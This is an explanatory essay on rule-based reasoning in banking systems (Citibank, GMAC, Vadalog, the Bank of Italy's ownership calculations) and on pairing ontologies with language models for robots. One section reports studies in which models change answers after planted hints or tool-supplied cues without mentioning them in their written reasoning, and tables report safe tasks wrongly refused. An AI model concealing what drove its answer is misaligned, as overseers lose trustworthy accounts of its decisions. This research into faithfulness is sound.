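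In the 1980s, many payment instructions still reached banks as free text by telex, and operators retyped them into forms. Citibank's Intelligent Banking System read the messages and filled in the forms. Keith Sawyer, who led the project, reprints a 1989 paper about it in *The First Banking AI Application* (2025). The messages were full of abbreviations and typing errors, and many came from people whose first language was not English. The program picked out items such as the name of a bank, then used rules to combine them, because the meaning of one phrase could depend on several others. It didn't decide whether to make a payment. An operator saw the original message beside the form and filled in any missing values, usually one or two.

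The system's explanations were short and practical. If a message named only "Credit Suisse", the system displayed a note that several branches matched and a list of them, with cities and account numbers, for the operator to choose from. The developers later rewrote the rules directly in the programming language Lisp, which made them ten times faster. But the rules were then no longer separate from the program, so a banker who wanted to check one had to read code.

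GMAC, the finance company of General Motors, lent car dealers the money to stock their showrooms and reviewed each dealer at least once a year. Its program ANALYST guided credit analysts through the review. Hutson, in *ANALYST*, gives an example of how it got from a figure to a recommendation:

1. The dealer has enough used cars for 73 days of sales, so it is overstocked.
2. The overstock ties up too much money, which puts both the dealer and GMAC at risk.
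3. The usual remedy for this risk is to sell off the stock.
4. In this case, it may be enough to sell wholesalers the cars that the dealer has held for more than 30 days.

An analyst who asked "why?" saw a passage written in advance by GMAC's staff instead of these steps. GMAC had considered the explanations built into its software tool insufficient for its staff. The program chose a passage according to the task it was working on, and asking again brought up a more general one. The passages were easier to read than a rule, but nothing tied them to the rules, so an explanation would be wrong if someone changed a rule and forgot to update the passage. For calculations, ANALYST instead displayed the general formula, the same formula with the dealer's figures, and the result, so an analyst could check the arithmetic.

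Dealers' financial statements contained many errors and, in a small percentage of cases, deliberate misstatements. ANALYST first ran a separate set of rules to find missing, inconsistent or doubtful figures. In one case, a dealer reported that the factory owed it more than GMAC's guideline allowed. The program used the allowed amount in its calculation, notified the analyst, and recommended contacting the dealer for an explanation. A robot could treat a suspicious thermometer reading in much the same way.

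The table's results for the Authorizer's Assistant come from Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. The other results come from people who worked on the systems.

| System | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Authorizer's Assistant | does the work of 700 authorizers; estimated savings in the tens of millions of dollars |
| Credit Assistant | one computer transaction gathers the data and gives advice, where a case used to take 22 on average |
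| Intelligent Banking System | finds over 80% of the information in an average telex, usually in about 30 seconds |
| ANALYST | 12,000 reviews completed in 230 branches; expected to save 55,000 hours a year |

These figures measure labour and speed, not whether the programs made better decisions than people. Judging that would require knowing how many approved charges went unpaid and how many good customers the company turned away. ANALYST's 55,000 hours were a forecast, and they work out to less than three hours for each of nearly 20,000 reviews a year.

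The Authorizer's Assistant stayed in use for years. BIZRULES, a website about business rules, quotes a vendor who said that the program had been in continuous production for 13 years, that American Express had extended it from one of its cards to all of them, and that five people maintained it. A vendor has reason to praise the product, but a company is unlikely to keep using a program for that long if it doesn't work.

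### Why these programs were not ontology reasoners

The early bank programs used production rules, in which the "then" part is an instruction to the computer. It can add or delete a fact, ask the user a question or start another program. Suppose one rule is "if a payment has arrived, delete the overdue flag" and another is "if an account has an overdue flag, send a warning letter". If an account has both a flag and a new payment, the customer gets a letter only if the second rule runs first.

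A Datalog rule without negation only adds facts, so the order in which an engine applies such rules can't change the result. A Datalog proof therefore shows that a conclusion follows from the rules and facts. A trace from a production system shows only what the program did on that occasion, and the program might have done something else if its developers had arranged the rules differently. ANALYST relied heavily on control blocks, pieces of code that determined which analyses it ran and in what order. Part of its knowledge of credit was therefore encoded in that sequence, just as MYCIN's strategy was encoded in the order of its questions.

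Each company also had its own vocabulary. ANALYST's rules defined "overstock," for example, and no other program could look up the definition. This mattered little while each program worked alone. American Express's Credit Assistant could use an account evaluation from the Authorizer's Assistant as one of its inputs because one company had designed both programs.

### A shared vocabulary for finance

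The lack of a common vocabulary became a serious problem in 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Other firms struggled to work out how much its many subsidiaries owed them, partly because their own databases listed the same company under different names and used terms such as "counterparty" in different ways. The Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO) is the best-known attempt to create a common vocabulary. The EDM Council, an industry association, develops it in OWL, and the Object Management Group, a standards body, has published parts of it as standards.

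FIBO defines terms for companies, loans, shares, bonds and derivatives, and the relations between them. It separates a company from the roles it plays, such as borrower in one contract, bond issuer in another and shareholder in a third. Linking each role to the same legal entity lets a bank add up its dealings with that company in a simple query, which it couldn't do if it stored the roles as unrelated records.

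An agreed vocabulary does not make decisions, and OWL can't answer some important financial questions. Determining whether one company controls another requires adding up shareholdings along chains of any length. OWL can express that a company has at least three owners, but it can't sum their percentages. Under its open-world assumption, a reasoner also can't conclude that a company is independent merely because the database lists no parent. This is sensible for ownership data, since an unlisted owner may have concealed their stake.

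Large banks now combine graphs of facts with rules. In *Use of Knowledge Graph and Reasoning in the Financial Crime and KYC domain* (2025), Gautam Verma of Barclays and Philip Foster of Oxford Semantic Technologies, the company behind RDFox, present work on combining the records about a person or company in one view. KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks banks must make on the people they deal with. One aim is to lower compliance risk, but the summary of the talk gives no measurements.

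### Who controls a company

Vadalog was designed for the kind of question that OWL leaves out. It came from a collaboration between the Bank of Italy, the University of Oxford and TU Wien, and it extends Datalog with sums, comparisons and rules about unnamed things. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger, in *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System*, show how three rules determine who controls a company:

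1. If x owns a share of y, then x commands that share.
2. If x controls y, and y owns a share of z, then x also commands y's share of z.
3. If the shares of a company that x commands add up to more than 50%, then x controls it.

Suppose company A owns 60% of B and 20% of C, and B owns 35% of C. A controls B by the first and third rules. By the second, A commands B's 35% of C as well as its own 20%, for a total of 55%. A therefore controls C, although no record lists a majority stake in C. If C owned shares in another company, the rules would apply to those shares in the same way.

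Summing inside a recursive rule is risky in general, because a conclusion drawn from a partial total could become wrong when the total changes. Vadalog avoids this by using sums that can only grow. Once A's share of C has passed 50%, finding more shares can't lower it, so the reasoner never has to withdraw the conclusion.

Baldazzi and colleagues state that the rules assume one vote per share. Many companies have founders whose shares carry ten votes each, so a valid proof from these rules could identify the wrong controller. To avoid this, a bank would have to store votes instead of shares, or add rules for each class of share.

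Another of their scenarios, on how financial trouble spreads, has two rules that ignore the amounts involved. One has an intermediary default if it is involved in loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. The other has every intermediary that is exposed to a defaulting one default in turn. Taken literally, these rules would make a bank with one bad loan fail and bring down every institution to which it owed a single euro. They are meant to illustrate the language, and they do this well because each default is an unnamed event that the chase has to create and pass along. But a supervisor who used them unchanged would get valid proofs that institutions had defaulted when they had not.

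Rules in finance can also depend on time and probability. In one scenario, connected companies join a watchlist when a shareholder has recently acquired a significant stake in a company already on it. In another, rules about collateral apply with probabilities such as 0.9, because institutions implement regulations differently. Exact calculation would take too long, so Vadalog estimates the probability of each conclusion by sampling. The estimate depends partly on chance, which makes it harder to check than the proof that A controls C.

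### Integrated ownership at the Bank of Italy

The Bank of Italy uses Vadalog in KG4VIG, a platform for the staff who supervise banks. In *Datalog-based Reasoning for Banking Supervision*, Bellomarini, Bernardini and colleagues concentrate on one of its tasks, calculating how much of a bank each person or company ultimately owns, called integrated ownership. Unlike control, integrated ownership is calculated by multiplying shares along a chain. In the earlier example, A controls C, but its integrated ownership of C is only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.41.

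The calculation gets harder when companies own shares in each other. The published example has these holdings:

- a owns 30% of b.
- b owns all of c, and c owns 70% of b.
- b owns 50% of d, and c owns 10% of d.
- d also belongs to a loop with e and f, through which it owns 40% of itself.

To define integrated ownership in such a network, the researchers use walks, which are sequences of ownership links that may pass through the same company more than once. The weight of a walk is the product of its shares. For x's ownership of y, they count only walks in which x does not reappear after the start, except at the end if x and y are the same company. Without this restriction, x's holdings in itself would inflate its stake in others. Then

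integrated ownership of y by x = the sum of the weights of all such walks from x to y

Consider c's ownership of d. The direct link has weight 0.1. The route through b has weight 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. But each walk that reaches d can continue around the loop through e and f and return to d, which multiplies its weight by 0.4, and it can do this any number of times. The direct link therefore contributes

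0.1 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.1 / 0.6

and the route through b contributes 0.35 / 0.6 by the same reasoning. The total is

0.1 / 0.6 + 0.35 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 + 0.58 = 0.75

so c's integrated ownership of d is 75%. There is a simpler way to see this. The 40% of d that d owns itself has no outside owner, so the other 60% represents the whole company. Of those 60 percentage points, c has 45, which is three quarters.

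Ownership loops can hide who really owns a company. If a owns 30% of company b, and the other 70% belongs to company c, which b owns completely, then a is the only outside owner. Its integrated ownership of b is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7) = 1, or 100%. A supervisor who looked only at the recorded shares would mistake a for a minority shareholder.

A single formula can calculate all these values at once. If W is a table of every direct shareholding and E is the identity matrix, then

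integrated ownership = D⁻¹ (E − W)⁻¹ W

where D contains only the diagonal of (E − W)⁻¹. The difficulty is the size of the table. The Bank of Italy's graph has about 182 million nodes, which are people, companies, banks and other intermediaries. A table with a row and a column for each would have more than 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, and inverting it would exhaust the computer's memory long before it finished.

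KG4VIG therefore first uses a program to find the groups of companies that own each other in loops. Of the roughly 64,000 groups, the largest has about 1,000 members and all the others have fewer than 50, so the matrix formula is quick to apply to each. Six Vadalog rules then combine the results along the chains that connect the groups. In the example, one contribution to c's 75% comes from the rule for direct links and the other from the rule for routes that start inside a group. The whole calculation takes about three hours on a computer cluster.

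The division also limits what the rules can explain. In c's 75%, the 0.7 and the 0.4 come from the matrix formula. The 0.7 is easy to confirm because it is c's recorded share of b, but the 0.4 depends on the holdings between d, e and f, and the rules treat it as a given fact. An analyst who traces the chain back reaches "d owns 40% of itself" and needs the formula to go further. The group sizes imply that fewer than 2% of the nodes are in loops, but a value from a loop affects every chain that passes through the loop. People who want to hide who owns a bank also have good reason to create loops.

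KG4VIG could close this gap by listing the group's recorded shareholdings next to each value the formula produces. A second program could then recalculate the value, much as a proof checker repeats a step. For a group of three companies, an analyst could do this by hand.

Written rules make some errors easy to find. As printed, the paper's rules for longer chains label the company in the middle with the group number of the company at the start. They also require these two companies to be in different groups, so the rules could never apply. This is surely a misprint, since the worked examples come out right. A proof checker would miss it because rules that never apply produce no proofs, but a person can find it by reading the rules.

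Analysts see the results as a diagram in which solid lines mark recorded shareholdings and dashed lines mark relations that the reasoner derived. An analyst can start from a bank and display its owners, then their owners, in the order the rules apply, until the chain reaches whoever controls the bank. Bellomarini and colleagues learned that a general-purpose display was not enough and that supervisors wanted one that used the terms of their own work.

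The paper shows that a central bank can run such a reasoner on real data at national scale, which many people had doubted. The system's developers wrote the paper, and it reports no test of whether analysts using the system find hidden owners faster or make fewer mistakes.

### Sentences built from the rules

A diagram suits exploration, but a supervisor may also need a written reason for a file or a letter. Baldazzi (2024), in *Please, Vadalog, tell me why*, notes that reasoners answer through logical steps but often require low-level queries, which non-specialists find unfriendly. Language models write much better prose, but a bank has to be sure that it leaves nothing out.

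*Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that explains conclusions using templates prepared in advance. The program analyses the rules before it has seen any data and finds the patterns that reasoning with them can follow. Recursive rules allow endlessly many proofs, since a chain of companies can always be longer, but the proofs are made of a finite number of recurring patterns. Each pattern has a fluent template. When someone asks about a conclusion, the program identifies the patterns in its proof and fills the matching templates with facts from the proof. The survey *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) also describes this step.

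For the earlier example, the result might read: "A controls C because A owns 20% of C, and B, which A controls with a stake of 60%, owns another 35%. Together these make 55%." These two sentences cover several steps, which avoids the repetition that made step-by-step templates tiresome for students. Suppose a language model then shortens the explanation to "A controls C through B, which owns 35% of C". This is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion, because 35% is not a majority. A reader who didn't know about the 20% might think the reasoner had made a mistake, or might not notice that anything was missing.

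The researchers compared their explanations with those of language models and report that the two were of similar quality. They also report that language models could leave out critical facts, while their own method guarantees correct and complete explanations. The guarantee is credible because the templates have a slot for every fact that the pattern uses. However, it ensures only that the text matches the proof, so an explanation can still be wrong if the share register is out of date.

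Their other argument was confidentiality, because a central bank can't send supervisory data to an outside company's language model. This argument is weaker now that capable models with downloadable weights can run on a bank's own computers. A bank could also address the argument about omissions by letting a language model write the text and having a program check that every figure and name in the proof appears in it. That check would catch the missing 20%, though not a sentence that swapped A and B. Templates still have the advantage that someone can review all of them once, before the system produces any explanations.

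### What bank examiners look for

A bank has to satisfy its supervisors as well as its own staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance for its examiners, on 4 November 2026. The title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the term includes quite ordinary systems. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), describes the guidance as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

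The framework groups sixteen subjects that examiners can consider under six headings: what a system may do, what happens if it goes wrong, which controls limit it, who is responsible for it, how the bank would recover from a failure, and what evidence shows that the controls work. The last heading includes documentation and auditability. An inference chain would help there, along with the records needed to replay a decision and the names of the people who approved it.

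OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system's risk by its consequences, independence and human oversight, not its technical sophistication, so rule-based systems get no special treatment. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By this standard, the Authorizer's Assistant, which settled charges by itself, would call for stronger controls than KG4VIG, which shows figures to an analyst, because a payment moves money even when the proof behind it is perfect.

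According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may consider whether a system's outputs can be explained or traced, along with whether an action can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. The framework also calls for substantive human oversight. A reviewer may need the expertise, time and authority to stop an action, and hurried approval of large numbers of cases may provide little real oversight. For an analyst with ten seconds per case, a four-step proof is little more useful than a forty-step one.

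The framework creates no new duties for banks, and its language is mostly permissive. It is aimed mainly at generative models and agents, while guidance from April 2026 covers models that are neither. The framework gives banks a reason to keep good records, but it contains no instruction to use ontologies or formal proofs.

### Why a bank is an easier place for rules than a kitchen

Banking suits explicit reasoning mainly because its facts begin as records, and much less because of the quality of its reasoners. A reasoner can read in a register that A owns 60% of B, whereas a robot often has to recognize facts from camera images. In many legal systems, the register entry even helps to make the statement true, because the company must treat whoever is in its register as the shareholder. By contrast, a robot's record that a cup contains tea does not affect what the cup contains.

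The rules are also often true by decision. A legislature that sets a reporting threshold at 10% can't be wrong about where the threshold is, whereas the 60 °C limit for hot drinks is a claim about what skin can tolerate, and it may be wrong. Legal rules lose this advantage when they stand for something outside the law. For example, a rule that defines control as holding a majority of votes won't identify a shareholder with 30% who may run the company because the other owners never vote.

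Banks also already have to explain some of their decisions. US lenders, for example, must give people they turn down the specific reasons, so a system that produces reasons saves work. Few robots are subject to a comparable requirement. Banks can also often wait longer for a result. Shareholdings change slowly enough that a three-hour calculation is still useful when it finishes, whereas a robot holding out a cup has perhaps a second. The card program had to respond while a customer stood at the till, but its facts were already in a database.

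Banks have a harder task than robots in one respect, because people try to deceive them. GMAC's dealers sometimes falsified their statements. The rules define a key person as someone who holds more than 30% of an intermediary, so an owner who knows this can hold 29% and put the rest in a cousin's name. Publishing rules so that people can check them also lets dishonest people avoid them. A robot checking that a cup of tea is under 60 °C doesn't have this problem, because the tea doesn't change in response to the rule.

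The evidence from banks shows that a reasoner can handle very large amounts of data, that an organization can maintain rules for years, and that staff will use the results. Critics of explicit rules have doubted all three. The evidence does not show that the method works on robots, because no bank system in this history had to recognize an object or control a movement, and perception errors caused most of the Legislated Planner's violations. The experience transfers best to robot tasks that resemble banking, such as checking a patient's recorded allergies before delivering a meal.

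Citibank's telex reader faced the problem most like a robot's of any of these systems, because it had to turn messy input into facts. Its developers considered it successful when it found 80% of the information, and an operator with the original message on the screen supplied the rest. A robot that identified 80% of the items on a tray would likewise need a nurse beside it to identify the others.

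## Joining ontologies to language models

Roboticists increasingly use language models to plan a robot's actions. Such a model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text resembles an inference chain but offers much weaker support for the answer.

Suppose the hospital robot used a language model to decide about a cup of tea, and someone had added "the head nurse thinks this one is fine" to the request. The model might write "The tea has been standing for a while, so it is safe" and have the robot hand over the cup. If the remark changed the decision, the text leaves out the real reason, and nothing in how a model produces text prevents this. In an inference chain, the remark could affect the decision only if a rule used it, and the chain would then list both the rule and the remark.

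A chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and its steps may not support that answer. A reasoner's proof may also differ from the search that came before it, but it still shows that the conclusion follows from its premises. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites cases in which models reached the right answer despite errors in their written steps, which suggests that they computed it some other way. A proof checker would reject such a chain at the first wrong step.

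### How often the text mentions what changed the answer

One way to test a chain of thought is to plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model judged that the text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no strong link to model size.

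Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that told them what they had supposedly answered before. The lower rate is a concern for robots that consult a log of their own decisions, because they regularly see what they decided before.

No single figure describes how faithful language models are, because the percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test but 39% in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed.

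These models write a long draft before a short answer, so it also matters which of the two a person sees. About 87.5% of the drafts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did, by a rougher count based on keywords. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. A nurse who heard only the robot's final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

A robot gets much of its information from sensors and other software, and the influence of these sources may be harder to spot than a user's. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models by placing a user's preference either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. In all 15, the preference was more likely to shape the answer without appearing in the written reasoning when it came from the tool. The models may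 not have needed written reasoning for these tasks, so the results could differ on harder ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that a task's difficulty influences how far the written steps determine the answer.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the text left out important parts of a model's decision. A correct answer does not show that the text is faithful either, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between correctness and faithfulness.

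Robotics papers sometimes quote such figures as if they described robots. *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) opens with the statement that reasoning models report their actual decision process only 25–39% of the time. Those numbers come from Chen and colleagues' test, which gave two models exam questions. Temel's own experiment used a small model, Mistral-7B, to plan for a simulated warehouse robot in 500 scenarios. Its safety checks reduced unsafe outputs from 18.3% to 2.4%, and one of them detected 94.2% of hallucinations (statements the model makes up). Neither result measures whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones.

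One of these checks has the model reason five times and takes the most common action. This removes some random errors, but all five texts could omit the same influence. Another check uses fixed rules, such as staying 1.5 metres away from an active worker. As printed, the procedure applies these rules to the first proposed action and then returns the action that won the vote. These may be different actions, so a real robot would have to check the winning one too.

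### The model proposes a plan and a reasoner checks it

Engineers can have a reasoner check the plan itself instead of relying on a language model's text. Suppose someone asks a robot for a glass of water. The model plans to take a cup from the cupboard because kitchens usually have cups, but the robot hasn't found one in this kitchen.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks plans against an OWL ontology before the robot moves. For each step, the system applies the expected effects to a copy of the robot's facts, runs a reasoner, and looks for anything that belongs to a class of unsafe situations. One of these classes covers actions on objects that the robot has not located, so a plan fails at "pick up the cup" if the robot has not located the cup. The system reports the action, the rule and the violation to the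 language model, which can then revise its plan, for instance by adding a search of the shelves first.

This rule applies only if the knowledge base records that the robot has not located the cup. If it contains nothing about the cup's location, OWL treats the location as unknown, and the reasoner can't classify the action as unsafe. The system is designed to ask the user about unknowns, but the detailed procedure as printed accepts a plan if its preconditions hold and the reasoner finds no unsafe situation. Engineers therefore have to make the software record important gaps explicitly.

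The researchers tested the system on a set of simulated household tasks, some of them unsafe.

| Method | Hazardous actions | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in writing, no checks | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| Same, with the safety rules in its instructions | 1.2% | 67.0% | 22.7% |
| Reasoner rejects unsafe plans without a reason | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
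| Reasoner rejects unsafe plans and reports why | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Putting the rules in the instructions removed most of the hazardous actions, but only the reasoner removed all of them. The last two rows show that the chain of reasoning is useful, because a model that receives the reason for a rejection can often repair its plan instead of giving up.

The zeros apply to facts that a person had checked. When Wu and colleagues tested their vision software separately, its scene descriptions were 76.3% accurate and took nearly three minutes each.

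### The model translates a request and a planner solves it

A language model can also do less of the planning. In *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the model only states the goal, using the ontology's vocabulary, and a conventional planner finds the actions. For example, someone may want to air the house by opening every closed door except the one to the home office. The model turns this into two conditions: the office door stays closed throughout, and all the other doors are open at the end.

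The planner can use only objects in the knowledge base, so it can't produce a plan that includes a made-up object. The paper's tests included ten impossible requests, such as one for a skateboard in a house that doesn't contain one. The system asked for clarification nine times and once made a plan for the wrong object or goal.

The system completed 89% of 150 ordinary tasks in descriptions of five buildings, while the better of two earlier systems completed 27%. When the language model, GPT-4o, wrote the actions itself from the same stated goals, the success rate fell to 31%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better unaided.

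The robot could have carried out all 149 plans the system returned, but by the paper's success rates, about 16 of them did not do what the person had asked. Most of these failures came from the translation, when the model matched a phrase to the wrong object or place. For example, if a patient asks for "my cup" and the model picks the neighbour's, the planner will produce a plan that the robot can carry out but that delivers the wrong cup.

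Nam and colleagues assume that the knowledge base lists everything in the building. In a real kitchen, a cup may be missing from the list because nobody has opened the cupboard, so the robot should report that it hasn't found a cup, not that there isn't one.

Language models can translate safety rules as well as requests. *Physical AI* (2026) describes RoboGuard, in which a language model turns general safety rules into specific conditions for the current scene. This model doesn't receive the user's messages, so a user can't prompt it to drop a rule. But if the rules omit a hazard or the description of the scene is wrong, the conditions will be wrong.

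### The model chooses which inferences to run

Some questions need an investigation whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. VADAOrchestra uses a language model to direct such an investigation and Vadalog, the reasoner used at the Bank of Italy, to carry out the inferences.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to put the reasoner's knowledge into the model. In *Fine-tuning Large Enterprise Language Models via Ontological Reasoning*, Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on conclusions that Vadalog had derived. In a brief demonstration, the model could answer questions about those conclusions, but it answered from its parameters, with no inference chain to support its answers. VADAOrchestra keeps the reasoner running, so each derived fact has an inference chain.

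The main example in *VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026) concerns concentration risk, the danger that a bank has lent too much to one borrower. A bank's exposure to a borrower is its total credit risk from that borrower, including loans and credit lines. An analyst asks what Bank Gamma's largest exposures are and whether any is a concern. The limit on each exposure is 25% of the bank's capital. The published percentages imply capital of $80 million, so the limit is $20 million.

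1. The language model selects prepared Vadalog programs that retrieve the bank's capital and calculate its exposures. The software adds the programs they depend on, which list loans and credit lines.
2. Vadalog finds two major exposures: $11.5 million to NeuralLinker SpA, or 14.375% of capital, and $13.1 million to DeepLogic Ltd, or 16.375%.
3. The model writes rules that compare each exposure with the limit. Neither exceeds it.
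4. The model detects a similarity between the two companies' profiles and runs programs that look up who controls them. Synthetix Global Fund controls both.
5. The model writes rules that add up the exposures for each controller. The total for Synthetix is $24.6 million, or 30.75% of capital, which breaks the limit.

The model never reads all the records. For large results it requests counts, statistics and the highest entries, so a bank's thousands of loans don't have to fit into the model's input.

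The fourth step is the weak point, because the investigation continued only after the model found the profiles similar. If Synthetix had controlled a shipping company and a bakery, the model might have stopped after the third step and reported no breach. EU law applies the 25% limit to groups of connected clients as well as single clients, so this step need not depend on the model's judgement. The software already adds programs that others depend on, and engineers could also make it look up controllers in every assessment.

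Even then, the model would have to look up who controls every borrower, and in the example it looked up only the two largest. If one fund controlled thirty companies, and the bank's exposure to each was 1% of its capital, the total would be 30%, but none of the companies would stand out in a list of the largest exposures.

### How accurate VADAOrchestra is

The researchers tested VADAOrchestra on 278 questions about anonymized data from a European central bank. They compared it with a language model agent that could call the same Vadalog programs but could not write rules and had no software to add missing steps. They also compared it with a system that retrieved relevant records and put them in the model's input. The table shows the share of each system's answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

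| System | With Llama 3.3 | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Agent with the same programs | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| VADAOrchestra | 0.50 | 0.65 |

With GPT-4o, VADAOrchestra led the agent by five or six questions, too few to show that it is better. With the weaker Llama 3.3, it trailed by about 22 questions, mainly because the model made mistakes when writing rules.

VADAOrchestra had a clearer advantage on larger queries. A second set of questions required counting up to 1,000 items. The retrieval system's accuracy fell to around 0.35 on questions that needed up to 50 items. The agent's accuracy fell from about 0.7 on small queries to about 0.55 with larger ones included, while VADAOrchestra's stayed at 0.63 or above. These scores are cumulative, so the easy questions in every average partly hide how each system did on the hardest ones.

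The likely reason is that Vadalog does the counting for VADAOrchestra, whereas the agent has to count in text. An agent that could write an ordinary database query could also count 1,000 records reliably, so the result doesn't show that logical rules are necessary. A fairer comparison would let the agent write such queries.

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024. Newer models probably write better rules, but they would also improve the agent, so the results are weak evidence of which design would perform better today. VADAOrchestra takes longer than the agent because it calls the language model more often.

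### What the trace guarantees

VADAOrchestra records each program it runs, with its inputs, and each rule the model writes. These records form a Vadalog program, which the researchers call a logical trace. Anyone with the same data and prepared programs can rerun the trace and get the same derived facts without the language model. An analyst can follow the $24.6 million back to the two exposures and the company that controls both borrowers.

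A rerun confirms only that these steps lead to this result. If the model had stopped after the third step, a rerun would still confirm that neither borrower exceeded the limit, and it would not show that the model had never looked up who controls them. KG4VIG, the Bank of Italy's system for calculating ownership, avoids this problem because its steps are fixed in advance.

Baldazzi and colleagues call the trace a faithful explanation because the software records each step as it happens. The trace is faithful to the calculation, but it doesn't record why the model chose the steps. For example, it shows that the model looked up who controls NeuralLinker and DeepLogic, without showing that similar profiles prompted the lookup. An analyst could ask the model for its reason, but such explanations often leave out what influenced a decision.

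The language model also writes the final answer, which is not part of the trace. The model has instructions to rely on the calculated results but could still misstate them, so the names and figures in its answer need the same check as those in a reworded proof.

### Rules that run but mean the wrong thing

Before Vadalog runs a rule the model wrote, the software checks the rule's syntax. This check can't detect a rule that is correctly formed but has the wrong meaning. With Llama 3.3, such rules were a main source of wrong answers.

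Suppose a model writes one rule that lists the amounts owed by each controller's companies, without the companies' names, and another that adds them up. For NeuralLinker and DeepLogic, the list contains 11.5 and 13.1, and the total is correct. But if two companies owed exactly $11 million each, their entries would be identical. Datalog stores identical facts only once, so the total would be $11 million instead of $22 million, and the rules would miss the breach. They would still pass the syntax check and work on the original example, and rerunning them on the equal debts would give the same wrong answer every time.

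The researchers plan to add more validation but don't specify how it would work. Competency questions would help, and for the bank they should cover two equal exposures and a controller with many small companies. Such tests suit rules that a bank uses repeatedly, but they are harder to apply to a rule that a model writes during an investigation, because nobody has prepared questions for it.

Another remedy is to have experts review each rule before anyone uses it. Wu and colleagues did this for kitchen safety rules that a language model had drafted from about 40 safety documents. The model had to cite the source sentences for each rule, and a program tested each draft for consistency with the ontology. Of 124 drafts, three experts accepted 63 unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32. Some drafts were too broad, such as a rule about all liquids that should have covered only flammable ones. Others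 described hazards that the documents didn't mention.

The review took about three and a half minutes per rule, which is quick for rules that a robot may use for years. But reviewers can miss things. One accepted rule, in the simplified form the paper prints, classifies a knife as dangerous if it has touched both raw meat and a vegetable. The rule has no exception for washing the knife in between, so a robot that followed it literally would never use that knife again.

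Correct rules may also cover the wrong dangers. When the system used only the rules drafted from documents, 11.0% of its plans contained hazardous actions, almost the same as the 11.9% for a model with no rules and no written reasoning. With only the hand-written rules, the figure was 1.0%. Many of the drafted rules concerned food contamination and chemicals, which the test tasks didn't cover. Those rules may still be useful in a real kitchen, but the number of rules is a poor measure of how safe a robot is.

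Recording a source for every fact helps people find errors, but it doesn't necessarily prevent them. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, used an ontology to select evidence for a language model that answered 145 questions about companies' financial reports. The model cited its sources more accurately than when a keyword search selected the evidence, but it didn't answer more questions correctly. It got only about one in ten right with either method.

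A stronger model also makes fewer errors, as the difference between Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o suggests, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Having several models write the same rule and comparing the results on real data would expose some of these mistakes, but not misunderstandings that the models share, such as taking "exposure" to mean only loans.

The most reliable remedy is to restrict what a machine-written rule can do. A bank could let the model combine approved rules freely but require an analyst to approve any new rule before its result counts. A hospital robot can't wait for approval during a handover, so its designers could let new rules forbid actions but never permit them. A mistake would then delay a drink instead of causing a burn. However, every mistaken prohibition makes the robot less useful, and the kitchen system already refused a fifth of the safe tasks.
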